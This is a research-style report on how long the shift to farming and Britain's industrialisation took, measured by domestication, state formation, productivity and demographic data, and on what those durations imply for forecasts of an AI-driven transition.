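# How long major civilisational transitions took, and whether that supports priors about the next one

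## What counts as a transition, and what its duration could tell us

A civilisational transition is a change in how most people produce and live that lastingly raises the economy's growth rate. There are two clear cases: the shift from foraging to farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the shift from farming to industry, which began in Britain roughly 200 years ago. Some economists and technologists expect a third, most often one caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them begin their forecasts with how long the first two took.

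Comparisons with past transitions have led to very different views of how long the next one could take. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, observes in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he guesses that a transition driven by AI will take decades. Aidan Goth's *The next technological revolution could come this century* starts from the same two events and finds them consistent with a transition of about three years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects the change to unfold "over a decade instead of a century", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

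Much of the gap between Crawford's and Goth's figures comes from what they measure. Crawford counts the time a new way of living took to spread, while Goth counts the time the transition took in the place where it first happened, because he wants to know when the next one will happen anywhere. Both measures are reasonable, and for farming they differ by thousands of years.

### Dating a transition

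The definition is based on growth, so it excludes many changes that people call revolutionary. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate about AI and growth, lists electricity, chemistry and computers as industrial revolutions that came after the original one. Each transformed daily life, yet growth in the United States stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. Under the definition used here, they are part of the industrial era rather than separate transitions.

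A transition starts when the new way of producing begins to displace the old one somewhere, and ends when most people in that place live by the new way and growth has settled at a higher rate. Neither point has an exact date. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but more than fifty years passed before factories used engines widely, so a historian who dates the start by invention will get a longer industrial transition than one who dates it by output. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how quickly a new technology takes effect as a classic debate about past industrial revolutions.

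This report uses three lengths of time. The local duration runs from onset to end in the place where the transition first happened. The spread time is how long the transition (or a single technology) took to reach most of the world or most users. The wait is the time between one transition and the next.

| Event | Began (years ago) | Wait since the event before | Local duration | Spread time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
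| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 | | | |
| Farming | 10,000–12,000 | about 290,000 years | about 2,000 years | 4,000–6,000 years |
| Industry | about 200 | about 10,000 years | about 80 years (Britain) | centuries |

Nearly all of these figures are Goth's or follow from his dates, but the "centuries" in the last column is Crawford's. All are rough, and Goth says he did not research the 2,000-year figure thoroughly.

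The waits in the table are less certain than they look because they depend on where the count starts. The second wait is 9,800 to 11,800 years if counted from the start of farming to the start of industry, but 5,800 if counted from when farming had finished spreading. The first wait has no earlier transition to count from, so it requires choosing some other starting event, and the appearance of *Homo sapiens* is only one candidate. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) starts two million years ago, with the early growth of the human population, which makes the wait for farming about seven times as long as counting from the appearance of *Homo sapiens*.

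### When it starts, how long it takes, how fast things grow afterwards

People who argue about "how fast" the next transition will be are often arguing about different questions. One is when it will start, and the waits before past transitions are the relevant evidence for that. Another is how long it will take once it has started. Local durations are relevant to how long the first country or company will take to go through it, and spread times to how long it will take to reach most of the world's workers. A third question is how fast the economy will grow once the transition is over. Durations are little help with this, and the relevant evidence is the growth rate before and after each past transition.

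Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If output grows by *g* per cent a year, it doubles in about 70/*g* years (the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69). Dividing 70 by the doubling time in years gives the approximate growth rate. The economist David Roodman reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year (70/19). Hanson estimates that output in the farming era doubled roughly every 900 years, which implies growth of under 0.1% a year.

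A forecaster can combine answers to these questions in almost any way. Crawford is cautious about duration, expecting the next transition to take decades, but fairly bold about growth, calling sustained double-digit growth at the end of it "not-crazy". Hanson uses a different quantity for each question. He estimates when the next transition will come from how many times world product doubled in each earlier era, and how fast growth will then be from how many times the doubling time halved between eras. Neither number gives the length of the transition, so he uses another rule for that in a blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, measuring a transition's length against the doubling time that came before it.

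Slogans tend to combine these questions. Hassabis describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He sees a very good chance of AGI within five years. The five years are the time until the technology exists, which is at most the onset of a transition. The tenfold speed is a claim about duration. The tenfold size could mean a higher growth rate afterwards, or just a bigger total change in how people live. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

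### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often, how soon or how fast something happened across a set of similar past cases. That set is called the reference class. A *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about unusually accurate political forecasters, gives an example. A good forecaster asked for the chance of a war between the two Koreas in the next ten years might start from the last war between them, about fifty years ago, which suggests a chance of no more than about 20% per decade. The forecaster would then adjust that figure for what is known about the present governments.

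The starting point in that example is an outside view, a forecast from similar past cases. The adjustment draws on an inside view, a forecast from the details of the case itself. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the best-known illustration of the difference, a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take. Their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He already knew this when he made his own optimistic guess. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

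Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the idea in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a version of which appeared in a volume on forecasting in 1979. They called the two approaches "internal" and "external"; Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later used the term "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Bent Flyvbjerg turned the external approach into a procedure for forecasting the costs of large projects, which the British government adopted for transport schemes in 2004, and Tetlock applied the approach to political forecasting. The terms are now used loosely enough that some writers want to drop them, according to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*. Here they have the narrow meaning given above.

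A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the specific evidence about a case. It can rest on a base rate, which is a kind of data, but also on a theory or a hunch. Kahneman and Tversky warned against treating "prior" and "base rate" as synonyms. Goth uses the history of transitions to build a prior for a fast transition this century. He wants to know how sceptical a person should be before looking at any evidence about particular technologies, and he expects that evidence to far outweigh the prior once it comes in.

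The inside and outside views lead to different expectations about economic growth. Roodman describes a sensible inside view in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less during this century, because population growth is slowing and countries that grew fast by adopting methods from elsewhere will slow down as they catch up. His outside view starts from the observation that growth has sped up markedly at least twice in 10,000 years, and that hardly anyone foresaw it either time.

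Flyvbjerg's procedure requires a reference class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. There have been only two civilisational transitions, farming and industry, which is too few to be statistically meaningful, and whether they are comparable to AI is open to dispute. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* raises the possibility that AI should instead be compared to the emergence of a new and smarter species.

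### Why anyone would forecast from two cases

Given so little data, the natural alternative is to model what causes transitions, but such a model is hard to test. Kahneman and Tversky describe weather forecasters as an exception to the usual overconfidence. When these forecasters give a range for the next day's temperature, the true value falls outside it about as often as they say it will, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and quick feedback. Someone who models civilisational transitions has neither. The standard test is to fit a model to some cases and see whether it predicts others. With two transitions, the modeller can fit it to farming and check it only once, against industry, and already knew how industry turned out before choosing the model.

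A long data series does not solve this problem. Hanson's contains 54 estimates of world product, most of them derived from guesses about population, but it still covers only two transitions, the shifts to farming and to industry. He fitted two versions of his model to the series, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other. Yet they place the midpoint of the last transition, when industry became the largest part of the world economy, more than a century apart, in 1903 and 2020. Industry's output doubles every 15 years in the first version and every 6.3 years in the second.

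In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman explains that researchers often draw a curve through the population record and attribute the misses to an error term they never specify, so "every model then fits". His own statistical model, which is more careful than most, does specify the errors, but this takes a great many equations. Even so, he thinks the data are so bad that the mathematics may offer no more insight than loose verbal argument.

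Counting past cases is appealing because a count has almost nothing to adjust, anyone can verify it, and a forecaster can compare it with a detailed story about the future. It may be the only check available on such a story. Kahneman and Tversky made only modest claims for the method, even where data are plentiful. They said base rates do not guarantee accuracy but give "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions".

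They also thought that some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique, with few or no past cases to consult. The next civilisational transition looks a lot like one of those. When cases are hard to compare, they suggested changing the unit. For instance, the costs of two dissimilar development projects are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets may be comparable. Forecasters of transitions do the same. Hanson uses doubling times instead of years, and Goth assumes that each transition is shorter than the one before by a constant factor. Two durations give only one ratio, so, as Goth says, two transitions cannot show whether that factor is constant, even by eye.

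## How long the shift to farming took

Farming began many times, though forecasters usually count it as a single transition. People in Southwest Asia, China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and several other regions each began growing their own local plants, mostly without contact with one another. Archaeologists can therefore compare how long the same change took in different places. Industrialisation does not allow a similar comparison, because every country that industrialised after Britain could copy it.

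Estimates run from about a thousand years to more than eight thousand, and much of that range comes from timing different things. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, distinguish cultivation, domestication and agriculture. Cultivation is working the soil and tending what grows in it. Domestication is the process by which plants come to differ from their wild relatives over many generations. Agriculture is a system in which growing food has become the main economic activity. The transition is complete only with agriculture, but domestication leaves better physical evidence, so the most precise durations are for domestication.

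### From wild plants to crops

Ripe ears of wild wheat, barley and rice break apart and drop their seed, which botanists call shattering. The ears of domesticated cereals hold together until someone threshes them, so the plants depend on people to sow their seed. The two types leave different scars at the base of the spikelet, the small unit that holds the grain. Archaeologists count these scars in remains of different ages to track how the non-shattering share rises. It ends up near 100% in wheat and barley, but can be as low as 70% in rice because weedy rice went on growing in the fields.

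By this measure, domestication took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years, according to Fuller and colleagues. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, give 2,000 to 4,000 years for wheat, barley and rice, and Fuller (2017), in *Long and attenuated*, gives the same range for the growth in grain size. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*, a study of an early settlement in Iran, has a lower figure of up to 2,000 years for Southwest Asia. The evidence for pearl millet in West Africa is thinner. Chaff impressions in pottery from Mali show that non-shattering plants predominated by 4,000 years ago, and Fuller and colleagues infer from them that domestication took at least 1,000 to 2,000 years.

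An older view was that the shift happened much faster. *Human-Plant Coevolution* traces that view to early finds of plant remains, mostly from the Fertile Crescent (the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to western Iran), which researchers took as signs of rapid change under strong human selection. A farmer who cuts stalks with a sickle loses the grain that has already fallen and keeps the grain still on the stalk. If next year's seed comes from the harvest, plants that hold their grain, known as non-shattering plants, become more common every year. Some researchers suggested that, with strong enough selection, they could take over in as little as 100 to 200 years.

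Later excavations made this hard to sustain. Larson and colleagues describe finds from the Near East that include field weeds and large stores of grain that was still wild in form. People had evidently cultivated wild plants for centuries before the plants changed. Once the change began, it was not unusually fast. Fuller and colleagues found rates broadly similar to those in studies of wild plants and animals, which average about 0.03 haldanes (one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation).

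The slow view still has critics. *When half is more than the whole* argues that archaeologists should reconsider how they classify shattering and non-shattering remains. It also treats larger seeds as an improvement to crops that farmers already had. If so, a duration based on seed size extends well past domestication. The point about seeds is fair, since Fuller and colleagues themselves report that grain size kept fluctuating after domestication was complete. The scar counts look more reliable because wheat, barley and rice all show a slow rise, but a mistake in classifying scars could affect all three.

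*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* finds that measured rates of both cultural and biological change fall as the measurement interval gets longer. If a crop changed in a few short bursts, with long pauses or reversals between them, even an accurate average over 2,000 years of scattered finds would make the change look uniformly slow.

Some crops did change quickly. On Cyprus, the grains of einkorn, an early wheat, grew larger about ten times as fast as on the mainland, perhaps because crops there could not interbreed with wild plants. Melon seeds in China became about 22% larger in 500 years, while barnyard millet in Japan took 2,000 to 3,000 years to grow by 20%. Larson and colleagues suspect that squashes, beans and root crops changed faster than cereals, because farmers handled these plants one at a time and could choose the best to replant. The familiar figure of 2,000 to 4,000 years therefore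 applies to cereals, which preserve well.

### From crops to a farming economy

Domesticated crops could remain a minor part of people's diets for a very long time. In the woodlands of eastern North America, people had domesticated several seed plants by 4,500 to 4,000 years ago but went on relying on wild nuts until after 2,000 years ago, so it took them at least 2,000 years to start living on their crops.

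Fuller and colleagues report similar delays elsewhere. In the Balsas region of Mexico, people were processing domesticated maize 8,700 years ago, and lake sediments show clearance for slash-and-burn farming from 7,600 years ago, about 1,100 years later. In the Ñanchoc Valley of Peru, starch on human teeth shows that people ate a range of crops by 8,000 years ago, some 2,000 years before the first evidence of irrigation ditches. Domesticated millets were in wide use in northern China by 8,000 to 7,500 years ago, but forests there did not shrink until about 5,000 years ago. In southern India, deforestation came only centuries after the first farming villages.

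These gaps differ partly because they are measured to different end points. A change in diet is close to what we mean by a transition to farming. An irrigation ditch or a cleared forest shows that farming had reached a certain scale, but people may have depended on crops long before they needed either. We therefore can't conclude from these gaps that the shift took more than twice as long in northern China as in Mexico.

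Archaeologists can say roughly when farming existed in New Guinea, but not how long it took to develop, because of the kind of crops people grew there. Old garden plots and the loss of mountain rainforest show that people were growing bananas, taro and yams by 7,000 to 6,400 years ago. They propagated these plants from cuttings, so there are no seed scars to count, and tubers preserve poorly.

Domesticating cereals took 2,000 to 4,000 years, and farming took 1,000 to 3,000 years to become a way of life, but these stages could overlap, so adding them together may overstate the total. Grain stores in the Near East suggest that some people relied on cultivation while their cereals were still wild in form, whereas people in eastern North America did not rely on crops until long after domesticating them. Goth's rough estimate of 2,000 years for the local duration is reasonable for either stage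 alone, but probably low for both together if they ran one after the other.

### How independent the centres were

Larson and colleagues accept at least 11 centres where farming began independently, *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* gives about a dozen, and Fuller and colleagues say there may have been more than 20. The boundaries of a centre are also uncertain. Archaeologists no longer think farming in the Fertile Crescent spread from a single core area, so it may have begun in several places within Southwest Asia.

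A region that domesticated its own plants did not necessarily make the transition to farming independently. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2025) describes rye and kodo millet as crops that began as weeds in existing fields, so the people who domesticated them were already farmers. Other regions domesticated their own plants but came to live mainly by farming only after better crops arrived from elsewhere. *Transition to agriculture and first state presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2021) lists Japan, southern India and the Mississippi region among them. The Mississippi region relied on crops from Mexico, so the 2,000-year gap in eastern North America ended with outside help and might otherwise have been longer.

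The centres also shared some causes. Domestication began in two main periods, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The earlier one followed the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. Centres that responded to the same change in climate are not independent evidence of how long humanity had to wait for farming. They are better evidence of how long the shift took once it had started, since the same trigger need not make each shift equally long. But wheat, barley and rice are all annual grasses that people harvested and resowed in much the same way, so their similar timescales may reflect the genetics of grasses more than how societies change in general.

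### The spread of farming and the rise in population

Borcan and colleagues also trace farming's spread across the world, using an atlas that divides prehistory into archaeological traditions, meaning groups of neighbouring populations with a similar way of life. Farming was the main source of food somewhere within the borders of 21% of present-day countries in 5000 BCE, 67% in 3000 BCE and 77% in 1000 BCE. It therefore took between 4,000 and 7,000 years from the first domestication, 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, for farming to become the main food source somewhere in most of these countries.

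Counting traditions instead of countries gives a much slower spread. Farming was the main food source for only 47% of traditions in 1000 BCE, at least 8,000 years after the first domestication. Neither count is weighted by population. Farmers lived closer together than foragers, so most of the world's people were probably farming well before most traditions were.

The rise in population is harder to date. *Scale and information-processing thresholds* reports rapid growth after domestication in many regions, but dense settlement came late. In 1000 BCE, when nearly half of all traditions lived mainly by farming, fewer than 8% had more than 26 people per square mile (about 10 per square kilometre), and about 17% had settlements of more than 400 people. Borcan and colleagues cite archaeological work finding that populations in Europe boomed after farming arrived and then fell, probably because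 of disease or exhausted soil.

A growth-based definition of a transition is hard to apply if early farming populations rose and collapsed, because there is no obvious century in which growth settled at its new rate. Hanson's 900-year doubling time for the farming era is an average over these swings.

### From farming to states

The lag between farming and the first states is one of the few durations with figures from most of the world. Borcan and colleagues collected dates for the territories of 159 present-day countries. In their data, the lag begins when a substantial population in some part of a territory came to live mainly on crops and domesticated animals, which could be long after the first cultivation. It ends with the first state, or the first large chiefdom that had absorbed several smaller ones. Their dates for states come mainly from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, supplemented by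 other sources where its coverage was thin, so each date is approximate.

States that arose with no existing state to imitate, which archaeologists call pristine, appeared on average about 3,400 years after the shift to farming, though the dates are rough. The average was about 3,100 years for all states that grew from within their own territory, including pristine ones, and about 2,700 for states that outsiders imposed by conquest or colonisation. The lag averaged 3,500 years where the first state appeared before 1 CE and 2,500 years where it appeared later. In individual territories, it ranged from about 600 years in Angola to about 5,000 in Turkey.

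The same pattern appears among the pristine states alone. Borcan and colleagues fitted a line to the eight present-day countries where such states arose. With both ages in thousands of years before 2000 CE, it is

age of first state = 1.104 + 0.414 × time since farming.

On this line, a territory that took up farming 10,000 years ago would have had its first state about 5,200 years ago, a lag of 4,800 years. One that took up farming 5,000 years ago would have had its first state about 3,200 years ago, a lag of only 1,800 years. Territories that started farming later seem to have formed states faster. Copying doesn't explain this, since these territories had no other states to copy.

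That result warrants caution. The eight countries contain only six clusters of early states, of which Borcan and colleagues regard four to six as strictly independent, and the slope is statistically significant only because of Mexico and Peru. The sample also favours quick cases among the late starters. A region that took up farming 4,000 years ago and needed 4,500 years to form a state would never have become a pristine case, because conquerors or colonisers would have brought a state first. Every territory in the data had a state by 2000 CE, so one that took up farming 1,500 years ago cannot show a lag of 3,000 years, and this cut-off accounts for some of the apparent acceleration.

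### How long societies took to become complex

Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, looked beyond the single threshold of statehood and asked how long the whole rise from simple to complex societies took, and whether it took about as long everywhere. They used the Seshat databank, which describes past societies in 35 areas of the world at 100-year intervals. Earlier work had combined nine characteristics, including a society's size, its levels of administration and its use of writing and money, into a single index of social complexity. The index captures 77% of the variation in those characteristics.

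Each area began its rise at a different date, so Wand and Hoyer aligned the records at a common year zero. Index values cluster around a low level and a high level, with few in between, and year zero is the first century in which an area passed this gap. For Latium, the area around Rome, that was 500 BCE. Twelve areas, including every area in Oceania, never passed the gap, which left 23.

They then fitted one S-shaped (logistic) curve to all 23 records together:

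f(t) = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))

Here b is the low plateau, a + b is the high plateau, c sets how steeply the curve climbs between them, and d is the midpoint of the climb. The curve fitted well, with a typical error of 0.11 on an index from 0 to 1. When Wand and Hoyer fitted it to a random half of the data, it accounted for about 81% of the variation in the other half.

A logistic curve approaches its plateaus without ever reaching them, so it has no natural start or end. Wand and Hoyer set these points by resampling their areas 1,000 times and measuring how much the estimated plateaus varied. They measured the transition from when the curve was three standard deviations above the low plateau to when it was three below the high one, which gave about 2,500 years. Using one standard deviation gave about 4,000 years, because it includes more of the slow change at each end.

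They also timed each of the 22 areas that passed both thresholds, without relying on the fitted curve's steepness, and found a mean of 2,200 years and a median of 2,100. Only the Kachi Plain in Pakistan and the Middle Yellow River Valley in China took longer than 4,000 years, and pristine states arose in both.

That agreement is evidence of a common timescale, though the areas look alike partly because the method puts them all on the same scale and lines them up at the same height. Leaving out areas that never became complex also removes any whose rise was very slow or had stalled. Wand and Hoyer point out that the 12 excluded areas had only about 600 years of records on average, compared with nearly 6,000 for the other 23, so they may have lacked time to become complex. The 23 areas were also not isolated from one another. None completed the rise under a continuous set of political institutions,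 and in most of them part of the rise came from conquest or outside influence.

The estimate roughly tripled during the research. The first preprint, which Wand (2022) posted that December under the same title, covered 18 areas and gave about 800 years. The revised preprint of July 2023 and the peer-reviewed version, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024, cover 23. Wand and Hoyer do not explain the change in the revised preprint, but a difference in method may explain it. According to the original abstract, the first analysis cut each record down to a central stretch without abrupt political breaks. The later analysis takes its main estimate from the full records and uses the central stretches only as a check. Stretches with continuous institutions contain about 500 years of data on average, and Wand and Hoyer note in the revised preprint that a curve fitted to them levels off too low, because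 they end before societies reach high complexity. Using only these stretches would therefore make the rise look shorter than it was. The five extra areas may also have contributed, but the longer records probably account for more of the increase.

States and complex societies were consequences of farming, so a forecaster who uses these lags is timing what followed the transition rather than the transition itself. The table includes both these lags and the narrower measures. Its longest entry comes from the view that plants began adapting to human activity 25,000 to 20,000 years ago, which *When half is more than the whole* disputes.

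| Start point | End point | Place | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants begin adapting to human activity (disputed) | First domestication, about 12,000 years ago | Earliest centres | At least 8,000 |
| Non-shattering wheat, barley and rice begin to spread | Nearly all plants are non-shattering | Southwest Asia, China | 2,000–4,000 |
| Non-shattering pearl millet begins to spread | It predominates | West Africa | At least 1,000–2,000 |
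| Domesticated maize | Slash-and-burn clearance | Balsas region, Mexico | About 1,100 |
| Domesticated crops in the diet | Irrigation ditches | Ñanchoc Valley, Peru | About 2,000 |
| Domesticated seed crops | Crops replace wild nuts as a staple | Eastern North America | At least 2,000 |
| Domesticated millets in wide use | Forest clearance | Northern China | 2,500–3,000 |
| First domestication anywhere | Farming is the main food source somewhere in most present-day countries | World | 4,000–7,000 |
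| First domestication anywhere | Farming is the main food source in most archaeological traditions | World | More than 8,000 |
| Reliance on farming | First state, with none to imitate | Six regions | About 3,400 on average |
| Reliance on farming | First state, imposed from outside | 72 present-day countries | About 2,700 on average |
| Low social complexity | High social complexity | 23 areas | About 2,500, or 4,000 with looser thresholds |

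## How long industrialisation took

Britain industrialised first. Its written records are far better than the archaeological evidence for early farming, but economic historians still disagree about how long the change took. The conventional answer is about 80 years, while some measures of the British economy give well over 200.

### The conventional dates

Most accounts place the Industrial Revolution between about 1760 and 1840. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives the usual period as the 1760s to the 1830s. The start date is based largely on inventions. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine, and James Watt patented his improved steam engine. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first long-run national accounts for Britain, which seemed to confirm this dating by showing that growth accelerated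 markedly over roughly the same decades. The 80-year figure that some forecasters extrapolate from is the length of this period.

Convenience also affects which start date researchers choose. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) begins its industrial period in the 1760s, partly because that is the traditional date and partly because the figures for Britain's capital stock start in 1760.

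The end date of 1840 is harder to defend, because a transition ends when growth has settled at a higher rate, and British growth was still rising then. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) estimates that industrial output grew fastest in 1842, at 3.0% a year, and total output in 1857, at 2.3%. Moving the end to 1857 makes the transition almost a century long, even with the conventional start date.

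### Slower growth from a higher base

Later research did not support the acceleration that Deane and Cole described. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) used new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates suggested. This implied that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as historians had assumed. For example, an industry that grows at 2% a year for 60 years reaches 3.3 times its initial size, compared with 5.9 times at 3%, so it must start 1.8 times as large to reach the same final level.

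Nicholas Crafts reached a similar result for the whole economy in 1985, though he had to infer some of the largest components. He estimated farm output for 1700 to 1760 from demand, assuming that people spent 0.7% more on food for every 1% rise in income (Broadberry 2010). Robert Allen later showed that historians could calculate farm output directly from volumes and prices.

The slower growth rates have held up well. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* estimated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital instead of quantities of output, and also found that it grew slowly from 1770 to 1860, accelerating modestly after 1800. In 2014 Crafts revised the estimates using new evidence on employment, which showed that Britain was considerably more industrial by the mid-eighteenth century than he and Harley had thought. Industrial productivity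 therefore grew somewhat faster than they had estimated, but still more slowly than earlier writers claimed.

This work makes 1760 a less natural start date for industrialisation, because an economy that was already quite industrial in 1760 must have begun industrialising earlier. However, none of it supplies new start and end dates.

### Six centuries of national accounts

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published annual estimates of output from 1270 to 1870, for England until 1700 and for Britain afterwards. They added up the output of farming, industry and services. Crafts and Mills took these figures as given and fitted straight-line trends to output per person, allowing the growth rate to change at a few dates.

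| Period | Trend growth of output per person, % a year |
| --- | --- |
| Before 1663 (excluding a jump at the Black Death) | 0.03 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 |
| After 1822 | 1.03 |

Growth first rose in 1663 and reached its modern rate in 1822, about 160 years later. Growth was uneven in between. Output per person grew three times as fast in the late seventeenth century as through most of the eighteenth, when the famous inventions appeared.

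These dates are uncertain. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from Broadberry's account of the period, and then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. An earlier statistical test by David Greasley and colleagues, which allowed two breaks in a series running to 2011, placed the breaks in 1582 and 1853, about 270 years apart. When Crafts and Mills let the trend vary smoothly instead of in straight lines, the margins of error became so wide that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant.

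Other data show a much more abrupt change. Yang and Zhu (2013), in *Modernization of Agriculture and Long-Term Growth*, find that English output per person was flat until about 1820 and grew steadily after that. They connect this to farm machinery, which hardly any English farms had in 1800 and which spread from about 1820. Industrial goods had been getting cheaper relative to food for more than a century, and they argue that growth could not last until those goods were cheap enough for farmers to buy machines and release workers. If they are right, a historian could reasonably describe the transition as either sudden or more than a century long, depending on whether they include the fall in prices that led to it.

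### When productivity began to grow

Output per person can rise because people work more days or because a plague leaves more land for each survivor. Bouscasse and colleagues wanted to isolate productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Their method needs only wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for medieval England. In its simplest form, with every variable in logarithms, it is

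w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l is the number of workers, a is productivity and φ is a constant. The term α measures how strongly a fixed supply of land pulls wages down as the workforce grows. The Black Death of 1348 killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy, so the rise in wages that followed gives an estimate of α. Any later change in wages that population cannot explain is then a change in productivity.

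England had almost exactly the same population and wages in 1630 as in 1300. If productivity had grown much in between, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which could not have happened if productivity had stayed fixed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

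On this estimate, about 210 years passed between the start of sustained growth in 1600 and the shift to a faster rate in 1810. The data strongly favour a break at 1600, but the 1810 date is less secure because Bouscasse and colleagues chose it in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution. Their ranges for the two growth rates also overlap slightly, at 1–4% per decade between the two dates and 3–8% after 1810.

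The size of the second acceleration depends on how Bouscasse and colleagues treat land. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, which needed land for food, fodder or trees. Coal did not, and its use in England and Wales rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850. They therefore let land become less important to production after 1760, and count the resulting growth as a change in the structure of the economy rather than as productivity growth. When they hold the importance of land constant, productivity growth after 1800 is 16% per decade instead of 5%, and the Industrial Revolution looks like a sharp break again.

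### Jobs and wages

Data on occupations give about the same start date as data on productivity. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi estimated in 2018 that farming's share of English workers was stable through the sixteenth century and began a long, large fall around 1600. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and Zhu's model, in which most workers have to stay on the land until farmers adopt machinery. Occupations give no clear end date, since people can keep leaving farming until hardly anyone is left. Counting from 1600 to the conventional end date of 1840 gives 240 years.

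Wages rose much later. Crafts calculates that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by 15.9% and real earnings by only 11.6%. Earnings did not start to grow faster than output per worker until after 1830. But the delay depends on which wage estimates one uses. Estimates of the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%, while output per worker rose by about 38%, so by the highest estimate earnings did not fall behind. Crafts uses one of the lower series and sees no good reason to prefer the higher ones.

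In Crafts's figures, most of the gap between earnings and output per worker by 1830 arose because British exports such as cotton cloth had become cheaper relative to the things workers bought. Measured against the prices of everything Britain produced, wages had almost kept up with output per worker.

Wages grew slowly by either measure, partly because the population grew by 1.13% a year in the fifty years after 1770, compared with about 0.36% before. According to Crafts, population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was a considerable change. Dating the transition by living standards would miss several decades of it.

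Occupations have the opposite problem. A farm labourer who became a hand weaver had left agriculture, but he used a centuries-old method. Workers could move in large numbers before their new trades became much more productive, and productivity could grow for generations before it grew faster than the population.

A transition, as defined here, needs both a change in how most people work and a lasting rise in growth. In England, the change in work was under way soon after 1600, but the rise in growth was not secure until after 1822. On that reading, industrialisation took over two centuries in the country where it began, and the conventional figure of 80 years covers its most inventive phase. One objection to the longer figure is that nobody in 1700 could have known that a transition had started. Song China and the Dutch Republic also had long periods of growth that eventually faded, and if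 England's had faded too, historians would not now date a transition from 1600. This gives forecasters some reason to prefer the shorter figure if they want to know how long a transition lasts once it is unmistakable.

### How fast other countries followed

British incomes grew slowly even after industrialisation was well under way. On Crafts and Mills's trends, output per person would have reached twice its 1770 level in about 1876. Even at the faster growth rate that began in 1822, doubling takes 68 years.

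Late industrialisers were several times as fast as early ones. Income per person in Taiwan rose from $1,400 in 1950 to $42,300 in 2016, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?*. That is nearly five doublings, each taking about 13 years. eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70* puts China's growth at about 7% a year over four decades, enough to double living standards every ten years.

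Birth rates provide a second comparison, with records from far more countries. As countries industrialised, death rates usually fell first and birth rates some decades later, a sequence known as the demographic transition. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) date both declines in each country by fitting a high plateau, a straight fall and a low plateau to its annual births or deaths per 1,000 people, and choosing the start and end years that fit best. The averages for completed declines are as follows.

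| Decline began | Years for death rate to fall | Years for birth rate to fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1870 | About 150 | More than 150 |
| 1870–1900 | 90 | 90 |
| 1900–1930 | 70 | 85 |
| 1930–1960 | 45 | 50 |
| 1960–1990 | Just over 40 | 35 |
| After 1990 | No figure | About 10 |

The last figure is far too low to use as a typical duration. The data end in the early 2020s, so the table can include a fall in births that began after 1990 only if it finished within about thirty years. Ethiopia's began in 1994 and was still going on in 2022, so the table omits it. The same problem affects the 1960–1990 group to a lesser degree.

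Fernández-Villaverde and Guner also measured how steeply rates fell, which let them include unfinished cases, and again found that later declines were faster. Across 128 countries, the birth rate fell by about 0.3 more births per 1,000 people each year when the decline began a century later, after allowing for income and the initial birth rate. This is a large effect, as Britain's birth rate fell by 0.36 a year. But start date, income and initial birth rate together explain only 17% of the variation between countries.

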